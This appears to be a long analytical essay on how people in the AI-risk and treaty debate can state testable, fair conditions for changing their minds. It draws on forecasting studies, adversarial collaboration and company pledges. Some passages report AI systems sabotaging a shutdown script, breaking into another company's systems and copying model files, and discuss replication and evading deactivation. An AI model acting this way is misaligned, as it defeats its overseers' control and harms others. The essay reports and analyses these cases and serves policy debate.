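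They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The argument expands on the one about rogue AI in the first section. If people specified an AI's goal slightly wrong, the AI would have reason to dismantle the environment humans need to survive, and it could get around any restriction, for instance by persuading people to act for it or copying itself elsewhere.

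Since experiments are dangerous, Kovarik and colleagues ask whether a mathematical model could settle the question of extinction risk. They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that dispute, however precise it is. A model of extinction risk likewise has to represent each step of the argument. It cannot simply label one action "help" and another "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the dispute. It must be possible to dismantle almost everything in the model's world, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the AI must have some way around its restrictions. Each requirement adds complexity, and a model that met them all might be too complex for experts to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk could be invisible to current science, whether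 or not it exists.

They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and it assumes unlimited optimization, which may be impossible in practice. But if they are right about the difficulty, a skeptic who will support a treaty only after proof of extinction risk has set a condition that nothing could meet in time, and so has a supporter who will change her mind only after proof that the risk is zero.

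Kovarik and colleagues allow that people might study parts of the problem separately, with simpler models, and people who write mind-change conditions can do the same. Barnett already does this with evidence about existing models. He thinks GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, which weakens the old argument that people could never specify their values for a machine. A supporter can answer that a model may understand values without pursuing them. She could then make her condition depend on whether models follow their instructions when nobody is checking, which someone can test without risking extinction.

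### Acting before harm appears

Some policymakers set a stricter requirement, that governments regulate only after researchers have observed harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly on the ground that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Tobacco companies also called for more research to delay regulation.

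Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. But they think ignorance is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, document shutdown procedures and report incidents. In their view, registering some harmless models by mistake would create little more than extra paperwork.

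The strongest reply is that acting without evidence has downsides too. Barnett points to nuclear energy in the United States, where building new plants is legal but regulators have tightened the rules so far that capacity has been almost flat since 1990. If AI could cure diseases, a similar delay would lead to deaths. Ball's objection applies even to a registry, since other groups may capture whoever runs it. Casper and colleagues respond that reporting rules would lead to tougher ones only if the information persuaded policymakers. This assumes that policymakers would respond to the evidence, which Ball doubts.

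The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong. A list of warnings that came true also leaves out those that didn't. Casper and colleagues make a convincing case for reporting rules, but not for a halt to superintelligence. A halt is substantive regulation, and by their own distinction, ignorance can be a reason to postpone such regulation.

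### What earlier action costs in false alarms

An author who fears that her trigger will settle too late can choose an earlier one, but earlier signs are usually weaker. They therefore cause more false alarms, in which people act although no catastrophe is coming. Sam, the skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and had a threshold of 10 percent, agreed to support a treaty if any two of his three indicators occurred. In 1,000 situations like his, catastrophe would be coming in 10. The table uses the probabilities given earlier, a burden of 3 for the treaty and an invented burden of 0.2 for reporting rules.

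| Sam's rule | Catastrophes that bring a response (out of 10) | False alarms (out of 990) | Total price of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty after two indicators | 5 | 28 | 83 |
| Treaty after one indicator | About 9 | 268 | 805 |
| Reporting rules after one, treaty after two | About 9, but only 5 bring a treaty | 268, of which 28 bring a treaty | 137 |

Acting on the first indicator produces almost ten times as many false alarms. Sam would also refuse to act on it, because one indicator raises his estimate to only 3.2 percent. The staged response in the last row suits him better. If reporting rules removed a tenth of the risk, his threshold for them would be 2 percent, so one indicator would be enough. In about four of the ten catastrophes he would still get nothing stronger than reporting rules, though the reports might reveal the second indicator sooner.

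Supporters can also respond in stages. PauseAI proposes that regulators approve particular training runs during a pause, so that researchers can learn from larger models. The error to fear here is false reassurance. If regulators relied on the safety test in the previous section, they would approve the 20 percent of dangerous models that pass it.

A condition also needs a default action in case the evidence is still unclear by its date. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of that, whether or not catastrophe is coming. If Sam's default is to support the treaty, he adds up to 297 false alarms in the 990 safe cases, for a loss of up to 891. If his default is reporting rules, the loss is at most 59. With no default, he keeps opposing everything, and a company that prefers no regulation can avoid it by withholding records. A default of reporting rules removes much of that incentive. But unclear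 evidence leaves Sam's probability of catastrophe at 1 percent, below his threshold even for reporting rules, so he would be accepting them to discourage stalling.

The remaining remedy is to shorten the lead time by preparing institutions in advance. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the speed of the Montreal Protocol to the Vienna Convention, which 28 countries agreed in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. The convention committed them to share information and gave UNEP the power to start negotiations. If states had an AI treaty drafted and inspectors trained before the runaway model appeared, the 61 months in the example would fall to 21. The limits would take effect in September 2030, more than two years before people lost control.

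States would have to pay for this preparation in every case, including the 990 in which no catastrophe was coming. If the treaty would come too late without it, preparation is worth at most 0.05 per case to Sam, about a sixtieth of the treaty's price. It is worth about 0.6 per case, or a fifth of the price, to the opponent at 5 percent, using the same indicators.

Institutions prepared in advance can last a long time. The commission building the test ban's monitoring system began work in 1996, and NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists its duration as indefinite, though the treaty is still not in force. An expiry date would meet part of Ball's objection to such bodies. But if an AI commission expired before the trigger occurred, states would have to start again, and the lead time would return to 61 months.

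## Whether both camps are held to the same rules

A condition can be settled promptly and still favor one side. Suppose a supporter of the treaty expects skeptics to name a test, a judge and a date, but says that she will change her mind "once AI is proven safe". The skeptics risk being shown wrong, while she doesn't, because she hasn't said what would count as proof. The fourth standard is that both camps should follow the same rules of evidence, which could mean three different things.

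| Rule for both camps | How a skeptic might break it | How a supporter might break it |
|---|---|---|
| State conditions of equal quality | He demands a dated forecast of catastrophe but won't say what would alarm him | She demands a precise trigger but will end a halt only when AI is "safe" |
| Let the absence of a trigger count the other way | He takes a year without a runaway model as good news, but ignores auditors who fail to find hidden goals | She takes the auditors' failure as bad news, but ignores the quiet year |
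| Carry the same burden of proof | He opposes all limits until someone proves that AI is dangerous | She opposes all development until someone proves that it is safe |

### Conditions of equal quality

Two conditions can contain the same parts and still differ in how likely each author is to find out that her stance is mistaken. Sam, the skeptic at 1 percent, agreed to support a treaty if two of his three indicators occurred. If catastrophe is coming, he has a 50 percent chance of seeing that happen. Nora, the concerned forecaster at 25 percent, would be reassured if her crux occurred, and she gives that a 25 percent chance if no catastrophe is coming. Sam would therefore be twice as likely to discover his mistake as Nora would be to discover hers. She could narrow the difference by naming a second event that would also reassure her.

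One objection to this rule is that the camps don't claim to know the same kinds of things. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the forecasters behind AI 2027 often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the forecasters ask about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They point to a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, which was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

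Both camps therefore can't be expected to give equal detail about the distant future, but both can still be asked for a trigger, a resolution source, a date and a response. Narayanan and Kapoor want better measurement of the present, and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system. It would report when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, which they say would test their theses much more severely. A skeptic who distrusts scenarios could use one of those capability thresholds as a trigger.

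### When nothing happens

Most people willingly count the absence of their own trigger as evidence. A skeptic who would be alarmed by a runaway model gladly takes a year without one as good news. People find it harder to count the absence of the other side's trigger, because a supporter then has to lower her estimate after a year without a runaway model, and a skeptic has to raise his after the auditors fail.

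The two needn't change their views by the same amount, since they may have given the event different probabilities. A supporter may also discount a year with few reported accidents because companies could be hiding some, but she also has to consider that they could be hiding good safety results for commercial reasons.

Three of the AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates for strong AGI later, even though that was inconvenient for them. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. According to Asterisk, their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario in April 2025. By November, they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model. They let evidence count against their original picture, though a later date is not a change of stance on a treaty.

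Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently say that no single release or breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, but they still need to name something that would. They also see companies' shift from building models to products as a sign that those companies may be accepting that success takes slow, hard work. If a reader counts that shift as support for the thesis, a company that succeeded without such work should count against it.

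### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whose policy prevails while the evidence is unclear. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen places it on people who fear AI. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, describes the essay as a manifesto from a man who wants people to stop "freaking out". Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the world was entering a danger zone. He complains that the main answer he gets is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

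In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. In their reconstruction, Andreessen argues that fears of extinction by AI are unfounded speculation because they are untestable and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The line about extraordinary proof is the models' wording, though Andreessen also demands a testable hypothesis in his essay.

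His questions are good and supporters should answer them, but he directs them at only one side. He also believes that AI will save the world, and he could say what would falsify that belief. A skeptic can also answer the question about the danger zone by naming the sign that would alarm him.

The demand for extraordinary proof is partly right. Sam starts at 1 percent, so he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 11. His doubt already makes that requirement strict, and if he also discounts the evidence because the claim is extraordinary, he counts the same doubt twice. Nora starts at 25 percent and has no reason to adopt his requirement.

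Truong and colleagues pair Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky describes an AI that finds security flaws, reaches the internet, moves to unmonitored computers, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. People can test for the early steps, and OpenAI's agents showed some of the necessary skill when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody can safely test the last step. The argument therefore has some testable content, which Andreessen denies, though he is right that its conclusion goes beyond what the tests can show.

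The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy places the burden on developers instead. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct his podcast interview, he thinks avoiding catastrophe would require a pause until developers have concrete, provable safety mechanisms, though he doubts a global pause is feasible. He also thinks no test can rule out deception, and that permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. So developers would have to prove something he believes nobody can prove.

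If Yampolskiy is right about that, his conclusion may be right too. But "until it is provably safe" is not a mind-change condition, because he doesn't expect any evidence to meet it. He could instead name a result that would make him doubt the impossibility, such as a method of control that keeps working as models become much more capable. Andreessen and Yampolskiy want opposite policies but have the same advantage, because each gets the policy he prefers for as long as the evidence falls short of proof.

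### When one mistake is far worse than the other

The main objection to equal burdens is that one mistake could be much worse than the other. States that adopt a treaty they didn't need lose some growth and perhaps some freedom, but if they fail to adopt one they did need, everyone might die. On this view, a rule that treats the two mistakes alike is biased.

The objection is right about policy. In the invented example used earlier, a treaty prevents a loss of 30 if catastrophe is coming, at a price of 3. Going without it is then a mistake of 27, while adopting it needlessly is a mistake of 3. A person who weighs these against each other should support the treaty when

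p × 27 > (1 − p) × 3

which means whenever p is above 10 percent. If she waited until catastrophe was more likely than not, she would be treating the mistakes as equally bad. The threshold of 10 percent already reflects the fact that one is nine times worse.

This is why unequal stakes belong in the decision threshold and not in the rules for stating and settling a condition. Suppose a supporter accepts the 10 percent threshold but also insists that evidence of safety be nine times stronger than usual because the stakes are unequal. She will keep supporting the treaty until her estimate falls to about 1.2 percent, when she is giving up 3 for an expected benefit of about 0.4. She has counted the stakes twice, and readers who saw only her published threshold wouldn't know.

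She might reply that extinction is much worse than the example assumes. If she makes the loss a hundred times larger, her threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and hardly any evidence could change her mind. She can hold that view openly, but a skeptic may believe that a permanent police state would be comparably terrible and multiply the treaty's possible damage by a hundred too. The treaty's expected damage then rises from 2 to 200, while its ordinary cost stays at 1, so his threshold is 201 / 3,000, or 6.7 percent. Before anyone could put the burden on whoever risks the worse mistake, they would have to settle which mistake is worse, and that is a large part of what the two disagree about.

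Thresholds and rules are not perfectly separate, because whoever sets a trigger also decides which errors to risk. If it takes five votes out of seven to declare a model dangerous, the panel will miss some dangers that a four-vote rule would catch, so a supporter would prefer four. The panel can avoid taking sides by publishing the count, so that each author can say in advance how a four-to-three vote would change her estimate. She might accept reporting rules on that evidence but not a treaty.

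Holding both sides to the same rules doesn't require them to gather equal amounts of evidence. Developers have the records, so it makes sense to ask them to produce most of it. The AI 2027 forecasters agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this, and both want developers to publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe. Requiring developers to show their evidence doesn't mean assuming it will be bad.

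### Conditions that opponents write together

An author who writes her condition alone can favor her own side without noticing. In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, often with a neutral referee. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to repeated rounds of criticism and reply.

Suppose Nora and Sam agree to rely on the panel of seven researchers who vote on whether companies can reliably shut down their most capable models. They choose the members together and write down these invented numbers:

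| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the panel votes no | 70% | 5% |
| Estimate if it votes no | 34% | 12% |
| Estimate if it votes yes | 4% | 0.4% |

With a threshold of 10 percent, Sam will support the treaty after a no and Nora will oppose it after a yes, so they will agree about the treaty either way. Both also have a reason to accept the test, because each expects it to bring the other's estimate closer to their own. Nora expects Sam's estimate to rise to an average of 8.5 percent, and Sam expects hers to fall to an average of 5.5 percent.

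This is a convergent crux, a question whose answer would bring two people's estimates closer together. The gap between Nora's and Sam's estimates is now 24 percentage points, and would shrink to 22 if the answer were no or to less than 4 if it were yes. A divergent crux is a question whose answer would push their estimates further apart. Suppose AI systems did most of the research at two companies for a year without a serious accident. Nora's estimate might rise to 35 percent because AI was advancing so fast, while Sam's might fall to 0.5 percent because nothing had gone wrong. They would learn something about why they disagree, but they couldn't use the event to settle it.

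Cruxes that both camps share can be hard to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI 2027 side, calls recursive self-improvement the key disagreement but "something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it isn't a crux for them. They think the two sides mostly talk past each other in written replies, and prefer moderated conversations in which each side can ask basic questions. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned and skeptical forecasters had different cruxes.

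Breaking arguments into premises may help. Truong and colleagues trace the dispute between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is any guide when there may be no second chance. They call all three researchable, but the last is much harder to turn into a trigger for changing one's mind, because the failure that would settle it would be the catastrophe itself.

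A joint condition binds only the people who wrote it. If Nora and Sam agree on a panel, other skeptics can still reject its verdict. The two sides may also reach agreement by choosing wording so weak that neither risks having to change its mind.

### A workshop that found too little disagreement

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the AI 2027 forecasters attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, as did the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future of AI and were surprised not to find any. Carlini then brought the two teams together to write the essay that Asterisk published in November.

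Both teams expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 forecasters agree "only barely". Both also expect the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. They consider alignment unsolved, want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and would not let current AI control nuclear weapons or data centers on its own. They disagree about later years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, although they accept that strong AGI within a decade would count against their view.

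Both teams also thought that AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither gave a probability. Saturation would favor neither team's view if both thought it equally likely. But if one team thought it 80 percent likely and the other 40 percent, it would favor the first team's view, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the teams had written down their probabilities, readers could tell whether they agreed.

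A test based on the share of research that AI does has the same weakness. Both teams expect partial automation to speed up research only modestly, because the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. They disagree about what happens once AI can do all the research. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that a lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is therefore weak evidence about which team is right, and a figure near 100 percent might come too late for a treaty.

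The teams promised to develop metrics that would distinguish between their two futures before either arrived. It is unclear whether they have published any. One reader of the essay suggested they start with a case in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of AI research tasks by 2027 but people still supply the new ideas. Each team could write down how much it would expect research to speed up in that case, and how much faster research would have to go to change the team's mind.

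## Whether people act on the conditions they state

Even if both teams publish such numbers, either could see the result and find a reason to keep its position. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested whether political experts do this, using forecasts from 284 experts on matters such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power. Collins, in a piece with the same title as the book, reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, yet did barely better than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes a 33 percent chance.

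### Experts who lost their own bets

To study how experts change their minds, Tetlock questioned them before anyone knew the outcome. Each expert said how confident she was in her own view of the situation, how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the best rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence she ought to have after each outcome. Tetlock called these commitments reputational bets. Once the outcome was clear, he asked the experts again how confident they were in their views.

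Suppose an expert is 70 percent confident in her theory that the Soviet system is stable. She says the chance of a collapse is 20 percent if her theory is right and 60 percent if the rival theory is right. If the system then collapses, her odds should fall from 7:3 to 7:9, or about 44 percent confidence. If she tells Tetlock that she is now 65 percent confident, she has moved only 5 of the 26 points her own estimates committed her to.

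These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Tetlock found. Experts who lost their bets changed their views less than their own earlier answers required. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, fell further short than "foxes", who combine many small ones.

CXO Advisory lists several explanations from Tetlock's book that experts gave when their forecasts failed, including that they were only off on timing, that it was a close call, and that they had bad luck. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to survive could say that the plotters of August 1991 nearly saved it, and someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could say that it still would.

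Any of these explanations may be true, but an expert whose prediction succeeded has just as much reason to ask whether it nearly failed. Tetlock found that experts used these explanations more when they had been wrong. That suggests checking whether someone who calls a failed prediction a close call has ever said the same about a successful one.

Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so they risked little by ignoring the probabilities they had given. A skeptic who publishes a condition about an AI treaty has more to lose. Tetlock's study can't show whether that would make her keep her word or defend herself harder.

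Each camp may also suspect that only the other is stubborn. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, tested a similar suspicion about American politics with 6,181 people. Researchers who had published opposing views designed the studies together and measured how far people shifted their beliefs toward new evidence about political claims. Conservatives shifted less than liberals, but only by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the effects of political extremism were also very small. The treaty debate doesn't divide people along the same lines, but a political label isn't enough evidence that closed-minded people are mostly on one side.

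The researchers in that study deliberately didn't agree in advance how large an effect would count, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. They planned to interpret the results together instead. That is defensible in research, but in a mind-change condition it would let the author decide afterwards whether her condition had been met.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The closest study of AI itself began with a tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

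The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field). For eight weeks, both groups read, forecast and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, where each had to summarize the other's views before they looked for cruxes together.

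| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimates | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their estimates | 4 | 6 |

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. Argument also didn't cause all of the movement that occurred, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates were reacting to the response of governments and the public. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent partly for that reason.

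Those three are the study's best evidence on whether people can predict their own updating. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about particular policies, concerned participants often said that adopting them would not change their estimates much. Several then changed their estimates substantially because politicians had begun to pay attention. Political attention isn't the same as a policy, but Rosenberg and colleagues consider the two responses inconsistent. These participants seem to have changed their estimates more than they predicted, whereas Tetlock's experts changed theirs less than they had committed to.

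Some conditional estimates were unstable even before anything happened. Participants twice estimated the chance of catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second deadlier than the first. The median concerned participant said 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour, so disasters that had first seemed a warning now seemed reassuring. Individual answers the second time ranged from 6 to 90 percent. A person who publishes the first number that comes to mind may later break her word simply because she has thought about it for longer.

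The groups also wanted different evidence. Skeptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction by AI at 5 percent or more in 2030. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If the researchers did so, the median skeptic's estimate would not change at all.

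Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible for a forecaster, but it makes a poor mind-change condition because it leaves out what the evidence would be. Also, if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to change their mind, nobody will do so first.

Even the best shared crux would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. One reason may be that the two groups disagree mostly about later decades. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Events before 2030 can give them little evidence about which date is more accurate.

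*Risk Analysis* published the final version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. Its full title refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report referred to its "potential and pitfalls". The sample was small, and the organizers chose participants for their disagreement and willingness to cooperate. They asked about the probability of catastrophe, not about a treaty.

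Most participants kept their views after hearing arguments, but this was consistent with the conditions they had stated, because the events they had named as cruxes mostly hadn't happened. Whether they will update as they said will become clearer in 2030, when most of the questions resolve.

Scholars in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration describe similarly modest effects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of them reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that nobody's had, and 41 percent that it was complicated. One objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science", but prior beliefs are relevant in a policy dispute because people act on them.

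### The METR crux

The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or "a project with similar objectives" would conclude by December 31, 2030 that "state-of-the-art AI models" have the three abilities in the table. The evidence in the last column comes from a 2025 experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself.

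| Wording of the crux | What the rules add | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication" | Detailed plans that the model can carry out without direct human help | Models could rent cloud computers and copy model files out of weakly protected systems |
| "effectively acquire resources" | The model obtains what it needs independently | Models struggled to pass the identity checks of service providers, but OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's systems |
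| "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'" | The model resists shutdown outside a controlled environment | OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, but in a controlled experiment |

No single item meets all three parts. The AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that the models it had tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. The 2026 attack involved much more capable agents, but METR's review covered how they behaved, reasoned and worked together. Nobody appears to have ruled on the crux, which stays open for four more years.

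A ruling would have to deal with the ambiguity of "avoiding deactivation". One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary asked whether it means that a model keeps copies with several cloud companies, so that another starts whenever someone stops one, or that it can break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The commenter thought the second much harder, since a human would need a team of engineers to do it. A participant in the study also complained that his forecast varied "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown.

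The rules leave "effective" to the standards of whichever project does the testing. If projects disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group that the organizers choose, decide which projects count. Open Philanthropy funded the study and referred many of the concerned participants, so a skeptic might not accept it as a judge. The METR crux could have used the arrangement that the rules provide for the study's question about U.S. regulation, a panel with equal numbers of members recommended by each camp.

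Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. One skeptic pointed out that a model might barely have the three abilities, might never use them, and might not harm anyone. Some concerned participants would be more worried after a "yes" because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner, while others would be less worried because the result would show that testing works.

One pair's estimates show how the crux narrows the gap. Blake, a skeptic, starts at 0.2 percent, and Yael, who is concerned, starts at 22.9 percent. If METR finds the abilities, Blake rises to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5 percent, which widens the gap. If METR doesn't find them, Blake hardly moves and Yael falls to 19.4 percent, which narrows it.

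Neither answer would reverse the stance of the median member of either group at the invented threshold of 10 percent. A "yes" would move the median skeptic from 0.1 to 1 percent, and a "no" would move the median concerned participant from 25 to about 23 percent. The crux is useful for learning why people disagree, but as a mind-change condition, nearly everyone could honor it without changing their stance.

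### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Organizations can state conditions too, usually as if-then commitments, which are pledges to take a specific action if a specific capability or risk appears. Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set safety levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level.

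The pledge had a trigger and a response, but Anthropic itself judged whether the trigger had been met. The original 2023 version already allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate.

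In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer and could be worse off, because the less careful developers would then set the pace. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

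The argument has force, because a lone pause removes only the share of the risk that comes from one company, so its r, as defined earlier, is small. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and anyone could have made the same argument then. The original pledge was valuable partly because it would apply when stopping was expensive. A pledge that lapses when rivals are close gives little assurance when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

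### Whether Amodei's call followed a condition

Seven months later, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, he called for global cooperation and wanted companies to embed outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, is the closest thing to an earlier condition for such a call. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI safety will turn out to be. In a pessimistic scenario, where nobody can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly less bleak scenario, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

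So Anthropic had said publicly that it might one day favor slowing down, and why. But *Core Views* names no observation that would show which scenario is real. It warns that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, and it sets no date for deciding and names no one to decide. Amodei's essay could be the alarm that *Core Views* promised, or he could have written it for other reasons, and readers can't tell which from *Core Views*.

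The Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific, and from October 2024 it treated AI that could automate much of AI research as a threshold. But the response it set was stronger protection at Anthropic, not a call for the industry to slow down. So Amodei's shift doesn't appear to have followed any condition that he or Anthropic had published.

The shift may still be reasonable, and it is consistent with the February decision, since someone who thinks pausing alone achieves little has good reason to want a joint pause. But critics can attribute the timing to recent hacking incidents, political pressure or commercial advantage. If Amodei had written in 2025 that he would call for coordination once AI led a certain share of research at his company, readers could have checked his call against that condition.

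### A fifth standard

The four standards mainly cover the trigger and the evidence for it. A condition can be specific, observable, timely and fair to both camps, and its author can still ignore it. A full condition also states how she will respond, but none of the four standards tests whether anyone can hold her to that. A fifth standard should require her to name a response that others can see, a deadline for it, and someone who will say publicly whether she has carried it out.

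The response has to be an action that others can check, such as publishing an endorsement of the treaty within 30 days of a ruling, because nobody can check whether a skeptic really believes that AI is more dangerous. The skeptic in the first section promised an endorsement but set no deadline, so she could delay it forever without technically breaking her word.

Public records are the easiest way to help people act on the conditions they state. They let others see when a promise is broken, though they don't force anyone to keep it. An author can post a dated text, with her estimates before and after the trigger, where she can't quietly edit it. Anthropic had published its pledge, so outsiders noticed when it disappeared.

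A bet can put a price on failing to act, provided it covers the person's response to the trigger. If a skeptic bets only that no model will escape its developer's control, and one does, she can pay and keep opposing the treaty. A better arrangement is a deposit that she loses only if the trigger occurs and she fails to respond. If she deposits $10,000, gives the trigger a 20 percent chance, and intends to do nothing, her promise has an expected cost of $2,000. If she chooses a trigger with one chance in a thousand, the expected cost falls to $10. The deposit therefore has to be larger for unlikely triggers, which are also the easiest to make promises about.

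A named judge can rule on whether the trigger has occurred and, separately, on whether the author has responded. The second ruling matters most for organizations, where a new chief executive may disown a predecessor's promise. A company can also require notice before it changes a pledge, or let outsiders veto the change. Governments can turn the pledge into law.

A serious objection is that people who expect to be punished for breaking a condition may state a weak one or none. Anthropic would have attracted less criticism in 2026 if it had promised nothing in 2023. Critics who want conditions should therefore treat a company that promised and retreated no worse than one that never promised. The standard can also let the author explain instead of complying, provided she does so by the deadline and the judge publishes an assessment of her reasons. An author who breaks a condition and gives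 a good explanation has still told readers more than one who never stated a condition.

### Revision and evasion

An author should sometimes change her condition. If her trigger was a score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, she would be foolish to keep it after OpenAI's audit. She might also learn that a treaty would work less well than she had assumed, which raises the threshold her trigger has to reach.

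When someone revises a condition they stated, the timing helps show whether they are evading it. The change is more credible if they make it before anyone can see whether the condition will be met. Their reason should also be new, and it should be one that would have led them to make the same change if the evidence had been going their way. For example, a skeptic who drops a faulty test while models are failing it is more believable than one who finds the fault on the day a model passes.

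The new condition matters as much as the reason for the change. If Sam now requires all three of his indicators instead of two, his chance of a warning before a catastrophe falls from 50 to 12.5 percent, even though he can say his standard of evidence is more rigorous. A fair replacement would leave him about as likely to discover a mistake as before. He should publish both figures and keep the old condition online beside the new one.

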